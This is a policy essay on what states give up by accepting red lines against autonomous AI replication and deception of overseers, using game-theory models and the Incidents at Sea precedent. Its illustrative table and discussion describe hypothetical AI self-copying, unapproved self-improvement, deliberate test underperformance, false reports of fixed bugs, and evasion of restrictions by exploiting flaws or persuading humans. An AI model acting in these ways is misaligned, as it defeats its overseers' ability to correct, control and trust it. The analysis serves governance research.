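# What it costs a state to forgo autonomous replication and deceptive AI

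## What the two prohibitions would forbid

In AI governance, a red line is a limit that states agree no one may cross, whatever the benefit. Scientists and campaigners have proposed red lines on subjects ranging from nuclear launch authority to child safety. Two concern things an AI system might do without being asked. One would prohibit autonomous replication, in which a system copies itself to other computers and runs there without human approval. The other would prohibit deception of overseers, in which a system misleads its developers, operators or regulators about what it does or can do.

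Both proposals aim to prevent loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrict or stop an AI system. Shutting down a system is hard when copies of it run on machines nobody knows about, and nobody will try if its test results make it look harmless. In a brief, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board lists loss of control among the possible results of AI deception.

Whether states would accept such prohibitions and comply with them depends partly on what they would lose by doing so. That depends on the wording, which varies a good deal between proposals.

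### The Beijing wording and what followed it

Several later proposals refer to IDAIS's nonbinding *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). IDAIS, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, is a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao started it in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines: autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, damaging cyberattacks, and deception. They presented the list to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS.

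The replication clause also covers self-improvement, since it rules out any AI system able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The signatories specified that this includes creating new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities" as well as exact copies. An AI system that designed and trained its own successor without approval would therefore break the rule even if it never copied a file to an outside computer. Because the clause prohibits the ability itself, a state could not comply by owning a system that can replicate and promising that it won't.

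The clause's requirement of both approval and assistance would give treaty lawyers trouble. Someone who tells an AI system to start five hundred copies of itself, and then does nothing more, has approved the copying but has hardly assisted it. On a strict reading the clause would forbid this, though the signatories probably did not mean it to. A state that runs large numbers of AI agents would want the point settled before it signed.

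The deception clause is much narrower than its title. It applies to a system that can "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross one of the other four lines. It does not cover a system that lies to a customer, invents a legal citation, or misleads its developer about anything unrelated to replication, power, weapons or cyberattacks. The word "consistently" also excludes occasional lapses. The clause concerns only what the AI system itself does, so a ministry that hides a model from foreign inspectors has not broken it, though it may well have broken any inspection terms that came with it. The organizers' summary, which refers to systems that "deceive their creators", describes a broader prohibition than the one the scientists signed.

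IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice in September 2024, kept the Beijing list but shifted the emphasis to proof, calling for developers to demonstrate to their own governments that a system would not cross the lines. The Shanghai statement of July 2025 dealt mainly with deception. Its signatories called for safety assurance from developers, verifiable global red lines on AI behavior, and research into systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter on AI safety in China, notes that earlier statements had mostly placed the risks in the future, whereas the Shanghai signatories held that some existing systems already show both the capability and the propensity to undermine their makers' controls.

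The fifth meeting, in London in April 2026, produced a declaration about criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors who might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). Loss of control appears only in a closing warning about what may come later. Keeping dangerous tools from criminal gangs takes little from the state itself, so a government can agree to it far more easily than to the two Beijing clauses, which would bind the state's own systems.

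The broadest appeal is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its lead organizers were Niki Iliadis of The Future Society and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organizations have signed it, including 15 Nobel or Turing laureates. They want governments to reach an international agreement, with working enforcement, by the end of 2026. But the campaign endorses no particular red line and leaves the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats, so its broad support is weak evidence of how many signatories would back the Beijing wording or accept what it would require states to give up.

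### Limits on use and limits on behavior

The organizers of the Global Call divide red lines into limits on what people do with AI and limits on how AI systems behave. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by Russell and eight other members of a council on the future of AI, makes the same division. A ban on police use of certain video surveillance is a limit on use. A limit on behavior applies to the system whatever its user wants. In the paper's example, an AI agent must not spy through webcams even when spying would help with a legitimate request. The paper lists "No self-replication" as a possible limit on behavior.

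Limits on use and limits on behavior constrain a state differently. Governments usually enforce limits on use with penalties after the fact, and the state keeps the underlying capability. A government that had promised not to use AI for some purpose could therefore change its mind in a crisis. A limit on behavior may require engineers to build the system so that it cannot do the prohibited thing at all, which is harder to reverse quickly. Russell and his colleagues think a useful red line has to involve "non-trivial compliance challenges", well beyond a filter on the system's output, because part of its purpose is to advance safety engineering.

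The Beijing replication clause does not fit neatly into either category, since human approval makes an otherwise forbidden act permissible. Much of the cost depends on this exception. Operator-ordered copying, in which people run more copies of a model on machines they control, is how any large AI service meets demand, and it would remain legal. Deception needs a similar distinction, based on who is misled. Armed forces and intelligence services routinely mislead their opponents, and an AI system that does so on its operator's orders (deception of adversaries) does not mislead the people responsible for overseeing it. The table applies the Beijing wording to some invented cases.

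| Case | Kind of act | Under the Beijing wording |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry staff start a thousand more copies of a model on the ministry's servers | Operator-ordered copying | Allowed |
| A model copies itself to a rented server without approval | Autonomous replication | Forbidden |
| A model trains a stronger successor without approval or help | Self-improvement | Forbidden |
| A model feeds false positions to an enemy's radar, on orders | Deception of adversaries | Not covered |
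| A model regularly fails tests on purpose, so that its developer underrates its ability to mount cyberattacks | Deception of overseers | Forbidden |
| A model tells its developer that it has fixed a bug when it has not | Deception of overseers | Not covered |

Adversaries and overseers become harder to tell apart once an agreement brings in foreign inspectors. If a government orders its model to perform badly while a rival's inspectors are testing it, the government sees the inspectors as adversaries, but under the agreement they do a regulator's job. The Beijing signatories wrote "regulators" without specifying whose. A treaty would have to count such inspectors as overseers, or the deception clause would be useless to the other side. Counting them would be a real loss for a state that had hoped to keep some capability hidden.

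The wording of the prohibitions can also greatly increase what a state gives up. In December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines behind closed doors in London, and The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records ideas that gained notable support there without full consensus. One was to ban AI systems from updating their own weights (the numbers a model acquires in training) in real time. Another was to deny advanced models access to the hardware that hosts them and to large cloud or financial services. This second rule would make unauthorized copying harder, though participants warned that a capable model might get around it by exploiting a security flaw or persuading a human. It would also block a good deal of work that operators had ordered. The Beijing clause is broad too, but it allows an AI system to manage servers as long as it cannot copy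 itself onto new ones without approval.

### Four kinds of cost

Researchers use the term alignment tax for the performance, money or time lost by making an AI system controllable and honest. Compliance cost is broader and includes everything a state gives up by keeping an agreement. For these two prohibitions, that means capability, performance, time and secrecy. The alignment tax covers the lost performance and time, and money is the usual way to recover either. If a state's engineers found a way to make AI systems perfectly honest with no alignment tax, the state would still lose capability and secrecy.

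A state that accepts the prohibitions gives up only the strategic capability, meaning military, intelligence, cyber and economic power, that the best permitted alternative could not supply. If it can get the same result by ordering the copies itself, it gives up nothing by forgoing autonomous replication. Self-improvement is harder to replace, because requiring approval and human help at each step could slow research that would otherwise run by itself. Participants in the London discussion thought that AI-driven improvement of AI had already begun, which would make any threshold contentious.

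Performance lost is how much worse a permitted system does its ordinary work because of the training and restrictions that keep it honest and under control. The Beijing statement doesn't estimate this, but its signatories called on developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety. They did not make this a condition of the red lines, and some of the spending might well produce better systems. Still, a government that met this target while a rival did not would spend at least a third of its AI research and development budget on work the rival could skip.

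Developers would lose time to testing, waiting for approval and pauses, though these delays need not be permanent. The Beijing signatories put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems will not cross the lines. The scientists at Venice added that states could require independent experts to approve the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, before a developer trains a powerful model any further. The London declaration is mostly about misuse, but its full text, which appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), includes a demand for thresholds set in law that would trigger testing and delayed release.

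A delay could also have no obvious end. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, treats self-replication as one of the easier lines to define because it consists of identifiable acts, whereas "power seeking" is hard to distinguish from ordinary efficiency. But when the post asks whether developers of today's large language models can prove that a system will stay behind a given line, it answers "probably they cannot". It would have them redesign their systems, or develop a new kind if necessary. The prohibition could therefore do a state little damage or be ruinous, depending on the standard of proof. A state that insisted on proof would have to hold back its best models until someone invented a replacement, while one that accepted good test results would lose far less time.

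A state that lets others check its AI systems gives up some secrecy. The Venice statement would give independent auditors access to a developer's staff, systems and records, and it anticipates verification between states, possibly through mechanisms built into AI chips. The signatories knew that this would worry governments, so they asked for research into methods that preserve privacy. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary on the site of Tsinghua's security-studies center, likewise wants scientists to work out how to check a system without exposing its weights or trade secrets. At the time of the Venice statement, such methods still needed funding and development, so a state could not count on them to limit the loss of secrecy.

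The first of two rival views is that states would give up almost nothing by accepting the prohibitions. No government wants a model that spreads to machines the government does not own or misleads the officials in charge of it. A state that promised to do without such models would give up about as little as the American and Soviet navies did in the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, when they agreed to avoid dangerous maneuvers near each other's ships. The Global Call's organizers lean this way when they describe red lines as the lowest common denominator on which states can agree. The Venice signatories made a similar assumption when they asked states to keep cooperation on safety separate from competition over capabilities, since that separation works only if safety takes little away from capability.

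On the second view, control is a handicap. According to Concordia AI, Zheng Nanning, a Chinese academician who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned against rushing deployment at a Shanghai conference that July. He said faster deployment could bring companies or countries a temporary strategic advantage but would probably weaken human oversight. The experts at the London discussion expected governments and AI companies to cite national security and the race with China, and to claim that superficial human oversight was enough to satisfy a red line. If they are right, those governments believe that control would put them at some disadvantage.

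## How compliance cost decides whether states keep an agreement

These two views differ over how much a state would gain by breaking the agreement. In a simple model of two rival states, with the danger held constant, both governments go from complying voluntarily to seeing no point in an agreement as that gain rises.

### A model of two states

Suppose two states have accepted both prohibitions, and each must decide whether to comply or violate without knowing what the other will do. The decision depends on six quantities:

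- G is the capability a violator gains, counting any performance and time it saves. G is negative if an uncontrolled system is less useful to its owner than a controlled one.
- A is the violator's extra advantage when its rival complies.
- R is the harm a state suffers by complying while its rival violates.
- q is the chance that a violator loses control of its system.
- H is the damage at home if that happens.
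- S is the damage to the rival.

All of these except q are in the same arbitrary units. A government that dislikes foreign inspectors can include in G the value of the secrecy it would keep.

Suppose joint compliance is worth zero to each state. If its rival complies, a state that violates gains G + A and expects to lose qH, so it violates if G + A > qH. If its rival violates, a state that also violates gains G, avoids R, and expects to lose qH, so it violates if G + R > qH. The rival's system may still get out of control and do damage S, but that risk is the same whatever the state does, so it doesn't affect the choice.

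If both states violate the agreement, neither has an advantage over the other. Each gains G but expects to lose qH from its own system and qS from its rival's. Both therefore prefer joint compliance if G < q(H + S).

With the invented values A = 2, R = 5, q = 5%, H = 100 and S = 60, a violation causes an expected 5 units of damage at home and 3 to the violator's rival. The table gives the payoffs for four values of G.

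| G | Violates alone | Complies alone | Each, if both violate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −4 | −8 | −9 | Each complies whatever the rival does |
| 1 | −2 | −8 | −7 | Each complies if it trusts the rival to |
| 4 | +1 | −8 | −4 | Each violates, though both would prefer joint compliance |
| 9 | +6 | −8 | +1 | Both prefer joint violation |

At G = −1, control is useful in itself, so a state would comply without a treaty. At G = 1, the states are in an assurance game. Each prefers to comply if the other complies and to violate if the other violates, so joint compliance and joint violation are both stable. At G = 4, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Violating is better for each state whatever the other does, so both violate and get −4 each, when joint compliance would have given them zero. At G = 9, even a perfectly enforced agreement would leave both worse off than having none.

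With these values, the assurance game begins at G = 0, the prisoner's dilemma at 3, and the range where no agreement makes sense at 8. The prisoner's dilemma covers such a wide range because a state deciding whether to violate ignores the damage to its rival and counts an advantage that will vanish if the rival violates too.

In the assurance game, G also determines how much trust a state needs. At G = 1, a state does better by complying if it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to comply, and at G = 2 that threshold is two-thirds. A modest compliance cost can therefore break an agreement between suspicious governments even though neither wants to cheat.

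G can differ between the two states. If one gets −1 from violating and the other gets 4, the first will comply whatever happens and the second will violate. The first state then ends up at −8, even though it correctly judged that control is useful.

Underestimating q, the chance of losing control, pushes a state toward violation, just as a higher G does. Suppose G is 1 and the true chance is 5%, but both governments believe it is 2%. They then expect only 2 units of damage at home, and the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If they believe the chance is 0.5%, they expect joint violation to leave each slightly better off, at +0.2, when its true expected value is −7.

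Even at G = −1, a state that estimates q at below 1% will violate the agreement to gain A when its rival complies. But this result depends on holding A and R fixed. If an uncontrolled system is less useful, it probably gives its owner less advantage over a rival, and does the rival less harm, than the values here assume.

### Fear of the other side

The assurance game is an old problem in international relations. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates it with Rousseau's stag hunt. Hunters who work together will catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers the stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others will chase a rabbit himself. States also face what Jervis called the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe.

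Jervis thought the fear of exploitation, which corresponds to R, drives the dilemma more than anything else. A state that can withstand being cheated can wait and see what its rival does. In the example with G = 1, lowering R from 5 to 3 makes compliance the best choice whatever the rival does. If R rises to 9, a state must think its rival is at least 71% likely to comply for compliance to be its own best choice. The American argument over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb was partly about R. Opponents of a crash program believed the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while its advocates said that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain".

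Governments act on the danger they perceive, and sometimes they overlook an option. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the outcomes if Britain built one, if Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. It left out the case where neither did, which is the equivalent of joint compliance.

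Inspection helps in an assurance game because it gives each side reason to trust the other. Dividing a large bargain into small steps also helps, since a state that is cheated at one step loses little and can stop. But neither can prevent a government from being replaced or changing its mind. Jervis also warned that a state can be too understanding of a rival, as British leaders were in the 1930s when they treated Hitler as an insecure man with limited grievances. In the model, a state that mistakes a rival with G = 4 for one with G = 1 may comply in good faith and end up with a payoff of −8.

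If A is larger than R, the game becomes Chicken, which Jervis also discusses. For example, with G still at 1, A at 5 and R at 2, each state wants to violate if the other complies but to comply if the other violates, because joint violation is the worst outcome for both. Each government then has reason to look reckless, in the hope that its rival will give way. Sharing evidence that loss of control would be terrible might not reduce tension, since it could make a threat to violate more effective.

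### What a good compliance record proves

States will probably comply with an agreement that requires them to give up little, but their compliance is weak evidence of what they would do under a more demanding one. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this argument in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* against scholars they called the managerial school. Those scholars had found that states generally keep their treaties with little enforcement, and inferred that violations mostly come from unclear wording, lack of means or changed circumstances. They concluded that better procedures and technical help would do more good than punishment.

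Downs and colleagues replied that states choose which treaties to sign. They compared the managerial school to a school board member who counts the wrong notes at concerts, finds no more in a district that has cut rehearsals than in others, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. The orchestras in that district may have chosen easier music. To account for such choices, they measured a treaty's "depth of cooperation", the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

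In one mathematical example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to reduce them. A 5 percent reduction will hold if each country responds to cheating with two periods of high tariffs. Deeper reductions make cheating more tempting, so they need longer punishments. Even a threat to abandon the agreement forever can sustain a reduction of only about 37 percent.

The same pattern holds when the two-state model is repeated. At G = 4, a violator gains 1 while its rival still complies. If the rival then violates for one round in return, the first state loses 4, which is more than enough to deter it. At G = 7, the violator gains 4 and loses only 1 in each round of joint violation, so the rival must keep violating in return for more than four rounds to deter it, and suffers just as much itself. If the rival catches only one violation in five, a single round of punishment is not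 enough to deter cheating, even at G = 4. These results assume that no loss of control is bad enough to end the game.

The historical record offers considerable support for Downs and colleagues. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those it had begun. The second agreement allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required much more, and its signatories broke it repeatedly. Japan's battleship *Yamato* was 95 percent heavier than announced.

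Rules on oil pollution from tankers are a more encouraging case. For over two decades, ships discharged far more oil than the legal limit. In 1978 governments began to require separate ballast tanks, and nearly every owner installed them even though they were expensive and reduced cargo space. Port authorities could see whether a tanker had the right equipment and detain it if it did not, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Governments could therefore enforce a costly rule once it required something inspectors could see and the penalty was large enough.

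Some deep arms agreements had no enforcement provisions, including the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Downs and colleagues suggest that these agreements look deep only when the new policies are compared with those of a Soviet political system that no longer existed. That explanation fits the 1987 treaty less well than later ones, because the Soviet Union lasted another four years. The explanation also makes the theory harder to test, because almost any unexpected success could be attributed to a change in what the parties wanted.

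Their argument also applies mainly, as they acknowledge, to agreements that the parties could gain by breaking. In the assurance game at G = 1, two states that distrust each other might both violate without a treaty but comply once they have one. The treaty would then greatly change their behavior and raise each state's payoff from −7 to zero, yet neither would gain by cheating. A deep treaty can therefore need little punishment if it gives each side good reason to trust the other.

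Even a shallow treaty may be worth having. Downs and colleagues see nothing wrong with modest agreements, only with taking them as a model for demanding ones. Their list of American agreements since 1945 includes the Incidents at Sea Agreement and the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The United States proposed the hotline in December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Soviet Union accepted the following April, though other arms control talks had got nowhere (Stanley Center, 2020). The hotline took no weapons from either side and only had to let the two leaders communicate in an emergency, when a misunderstanding might kill millions of people.

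According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, France set up its own hotline to Moscow under a 1966 accord, and Britain followed in 1967. This is evidence that governments valued hotlines, but it doesn't show how many accidents the hotlines prevented. An AI agreement that was easy to comply with might do similar good if the main danger were carelessness or a mistaken belief about q. It would do much less to restrain a government that understood the risk and still expected to gain from a violation.

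### Choosing how much risk to run

The two-state model treats q as fixed, but a state in a race can choose to accept more risk to finish sooner. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice for n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

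A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The teams have no agreement, and each picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others do.

If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, a team that lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The expected loss is ε/n, because the team wins one time in n and then faces the added risk. The gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that figure is 1 or more, the teams choose full safety. Otherwise, safety falls as the number of teams n or their enmity e rises.

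The maximum capability, μ, is the part of this model closest to compliance cost. When μ is high, skill mostly decides the race, and skimping on safety gains a team little. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, the model's risk of disaster is 50 percent if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 67 percent if each team knows only its own or if all capabilities are public. Doubling μ reduces the risk to zero when no capabilities are known, to 33 percent when each team knows only its own, and to 42 percent when all are public.

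Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information made the race more dangerous. A team that knows it has a close rival has more reason to cut corners than one that doesn't know where its rivals stand. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager later qualified this finding in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). In their model, states that learn each other's capabilities may also find that one is far ahead, and so compete less. This makes public information safer than private information, except in races where a small lead makes victory much more likely.

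Neither result is an argument against inspecting for compliance. These models deal with information about a rival's capability, while an inspector in an assurance game provides evidence that the rival is complying. But inspectors may not be able to provide that evidence without also showing how capable the rival is, and an inspection that revealed a narrow capability gap could make both governments more inclined to hurry.

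Both models settle the race in a single round. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), allows states to wait. Two states gain knowledge of a technology over time, at a partly random pace. In each period, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. Deploying the most powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt its rival as well. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy safely. The model assumes that losing the race is bad but a disaster is worse.

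Stafford and colleagues found that safer technology can make a disaster more likely. In one example, enmity is fairly low, one state is ahead, and each deployment of a state's most powerful version of the technology carries some risk of disaster. If that risk is above about 20 percent, neither state deploys anything while the gap remains. If engineers reduce it to just under 17 percent, both states deploy their most powerful versions at every stage, and the overall risk goes up. The researchers considered only the least dangerous equilibrium for each level of risk, so states that coordinated badly might do worse.

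The two-state model shows the same effect. Suppose G = 1 and better engineering lowers q from 5% to 2%. Before the change, the states could each get zero by trusting each other. Now they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and each can expect −2.2 if their agreement collapses. If q fell to 0.5%, each could expect +0.2 without an agreement. Safety research that makes a forbidden system somewhat less dangerous may therefore undermine a prohibition, while research that makes permitted systems more useful lowers G and strengthens it.

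Stafford and colleagues also found that a close race can be safer than an unequal one. A state far behind has no chance of winning, so it waits. But one that is behind, could still win, and dreads losing may deploy a system it barely understands. The leader, seeing this, may rush too, to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard caught up, it could deploy an equally powerful system at less risk. Stafford and colleagues caution against concluding that other countries should help it do so, since reducing enmity may work better and greater enmity never lowers the risk in their model.

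A leader could also give the laggard a reason to abstain. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyzes a bargain in which the laggard forgoes one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If the laggard cheats, it loses access to those discoveries, so it gains less from violating the agreement. In some circumstances this is enough to make the agreement self-enforcing, though the leader has to give its rival something useful.

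## Why the Incidents at Sea Agreement was cheap to keep

Under the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the American and Soviet navies each gave up some dangerous habits and got safer voyages in return, so neither had to pay the other to comply. It became the usual model of a safety agreement that demands little of its parties, but the negotiators left out a good deal to keep those demands small.

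### Collisions and close passes

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Navy grew from a coastal force into one that could sail to any trouble spot where American ships operated, according to Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. Ships bumped each other on purpose and aircraft made mock attacks. On May 25, 1968, a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes by the carrier USS *Essex*, tried another, and crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its whole crew, according to Pedrozo's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (2012). Soviet warships also collided with the destroyer USS *Walker* in the Sea of Japan after the destroyer moved to stop them from disrupting flights from the carrier *Hornet*.

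The Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea* explains that both governments came to fear that an accident like these could start a war. The United States proposed talks in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Naval staffs then agreed on the text in two nine-day sessions, largely out of public view. Navy Secretary John Warner and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed it in Moscow on May 25, 1972, four years to the day after the Tu-16 crash.

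The agreement required commanders to follow the international rules for preventing collisions, which a careful captain would have done anyway. It added rules on the ways the two navies had been harassing each other. The table lists the main added rules and what each still allowed a crew to do.

| Rule | What a crew could still do |
|---|---|
| Ships may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects toward them or light up their bridges | Carry the same weapons and train with them elsewhere |
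| Surveillance ships must stay far enough away to avoid a collision | Go on watching |
| Ships must keep clear of vessels that are launching or recovering aircraft | Follow the carrier |
| Pilots may not simulate attacks, perform aerobatics over ships or drop dangerous objects near them | Fly past and take photographs |
| Ships in sight of each other must use agreed signals | Choose their own course within the collision rules |
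| Each side must announce operations that could endanger ships or aircraft, usually three to five days ahead | Carry out the operation |

If something went wrong, the two sides exchanged information through the naval attachés in each other's capitals. Delegations also met every year to review the incidents. Their first meeting, in May 1973, produced a protocol that extended the ban on simulated attacks to nonmilitary ships. As the Federation of American Scientists points out, the agreement did not directly affect the size, weapons or structure of either fleet, so a navy could comply and still be just as able to fight a war.

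Complying also required giving up little secrecy. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) reports that before the first review, the head of the American delegation, Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, told his team to "take no interest whatsoever in any kinds of secrets" and added that he didn't care if the Soviets were building seventeen aircraft carriers. Weinel could say this because he could tell whether a Soviet ship had come too close to an American one without knowing what was inside it.

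### What Washington refused to discuss

The Soviets asked for fixed distances that ships and aircraft would have to keep from one another, but the U.S. Navy refused. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the agreement was possible only because Moscow accepted general rules of conduct instead, on the understanding that the two sides could return to the question later. A fixed distance would have been easier to check, but it would have limited how closely an American crew could watch a Soviet ship. Forty-five years later, Russian officials were still asking for a fixed distance, and the U.S. Navy still opposed it.

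Smith records that Washington also insisted on leaving out rules for encounters between submarines. In the first round of talks, the American delegation had no authority to discuss most problems between aircraft in flight. Sonnenfeldt (1971), in *NSSM ON US-SOVIET INCIDENTS AT SEA TALKS*, a memorandum to National Security Adviser Henry Kissinger, thought a more formal understanding was probably in America's interest, but he wanted a study first to make sure the American position in any second round would protect "our operational and intelligence interests". According to an accompanying memorandum for Nixon, the first round had gone well partly because the Soviets had been willing to put off the subjects the Americans would not discuss.

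A week later, in *National Security Study Memorandum 140*, Kissinger (1971) told the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA to assess the advantages and risks of another round, with particular attention to American aircraft flying near Soviet aircraft and ships. The final text did cover aircraft, but mostly by requiring pilots to be careful and to avoid stunts and mock attacks. American officials had therefore examined the agreement's burdens before signing it and had removed the parts they expected to be burdensome.

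The United States was far less accommodating when the Soviet Union later proposed naval agreements that would have restricted its navy more. From 1986, Moscow suggested keeping both fleets out of certain seas, limiting exercises, creating sanctuaries where no one could hunt submarines, and making ships announce whether they carried nuclear weapons when visiting a port. *Within and Beyond Naval Confidence-Building* (Lacy 1991), a RAND study for the Pentagon, describes the American response as consistently negative. The United States lies between two oceans and depends on them to reach its allies, so Washington believed that limits that were equal on paper would hurt it much more than they would hurt the Soviet Union. Lacy sorted such measures into the "manageable but marginal" and the "unmanageable and unacceptable". The 1972 agreement, which the United States had proposed, was in the first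 group.

Moscow may even have gained by complying. The Soviet Union was traditionally a land power, and the agreement gave its navy a direct relationship with its American counterpart, which the Red Army did not have. Captain Edward Melanson, who served on the American delegation, thought Soviet naval officers valued the agreement for this reason, while the Americans saw it as a technical arrangement. If he was right, the Soviet Navy had a reason to comply besides avoiding collisions.

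### How the agreement held up

Within two years the number of incidents fell from about 100 a year to 40, according to Pedrozo. Relations between the two governments were also improving at the time, so the agreement may not explain the whole decline. Its record when relations were worse is more informative. When Egypt and Syria went to war with Israel in October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposite sides, and no serious incident occurred between them.

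The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 led to a harder test. The following spring the Americans sent a landing ship, the USS *Harlan County*, to observe Soviet antisubmarine exercises in the Barents Sea. They complained that Soviet ships and aircraft had broken the rules six times between April 11 and 18, and two more incidents followed. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the U.S. Navy, considered postponing the annual review, due to start in Moscow on May 12. According to Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, a Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, argued against postponement, warning that the Soviets might treat it as a breach and demand a new negotiation. He also pointed out that the review was where the United States was supposed to complain about violations.

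The American delegation went but declined the more lavish entertainments. Its Soviet hosts were offended and kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The talks stayed austere for several years. Soviet visitors had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 their American hosts took them to the Smithsonian museums and a home and garden store in Virginia.

In 1983 Navy Secretary John Lehman said the agreement had "worked very well". When the Americans saw a pattern of harassment, they raised it at the next review, and the harassment stopped. The Americans also made changes after the Soviets objected to how U.S. pilots approached Soviet bombers flying toward American exercises. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that September, Soviet ships interfered with the American and Japanese search for the wreckage. The Americans protested under the agreement,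 and the interference stopped. In 1985 Lehman said that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. He was not a neutral judge of his own navy's diplomacy, but Sean Lynn-Jones, a political scientist, reached a similar view that year in his study *A Quiet Success for Arms Control*.

The two navies still clashed when a legal claim was at stake or a government wanted to intimidate the other side. In 1988 Soviet ships bumped American ones that were asserting a right to pass through Soviet territorial waters in the Black Sea. The 1972 agreement dealt with the high seas, and backing off would have meant conceding a legal claim, so the governments had to negotiate a separate understanding about the law. In the 2010s, after Russia intervened in Ukraine and Syria, Russian jets again flew very close to American ships and aircraft. In November 2017 one came within 50 feet of a patrol plane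 over the Black Sea. The two sides had held a review that July, so annual meetings evidently could not restrain pilots whose government wanted them to intimidate.

Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, is more critical of the agreement. In a talk summarized in the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition?*, he used American records of the negotiations to argue that each government cared most about reducing incidents in a way that suited its own strategy and tactics. In his view, the agreement did not ease the tension between them and "merely changed the form of confrontation". The evidence from the negotiations supports his account of their motives. It is also consistent with the fall in incidents, since a navy can stop ramming its rival's ships and still prepare to sink them. His criticism is a reason to doubt that a safety agreement that is easy to keep will make rivals friendlier.

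### Military value and the survival of bans

Weapons bans provide a wider test of whether states comply with agreements because they give up little by doing so. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) compares attempts at arms control from ancient prohibitions on poison to modern treaties, and groups the reasons for success into desirability and feasibility. Desirability weighs a weapon's military value against how horrible or destabilizing states think it is. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states can comply and can tell if others are complying, and how many states have to take part.

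They consider military value the most important influence on whether states want a ban. States have controlled chemical weapons much better than nuclear weapons, even though nuclear weapons cause more suffering, because nuclear weapons give their owners a decisive advantage. Most successful bans cover weapons that were not especially effective, as Downs and colleagues would have expected.

Chemical weapons show that military value alone does not explain whether states forgo a weapon. Even the threat of gas makes enemy soldiers fight in masks, which restrict their view and breathing and spoil their aim. Armies would use gas much more often if usefulness were all that mattered. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the restraint to the suffering gas causes and, above all, to fear that the enemy will respond in kind. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a power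 that could retaliate with it. A government may therefore forgo a useful weapon if its rival does the same, as in an assurance game.

Narrow wording can also reduce what a state gives up. The ban on lasers designed to blind people permanently still allows "dazzlers", which blind them temporarily. Armies lost little because dazzlers served much the same purpose. The Beijing clause on replication is similarly narrow, since it lets people order as many copies of a model as they like.

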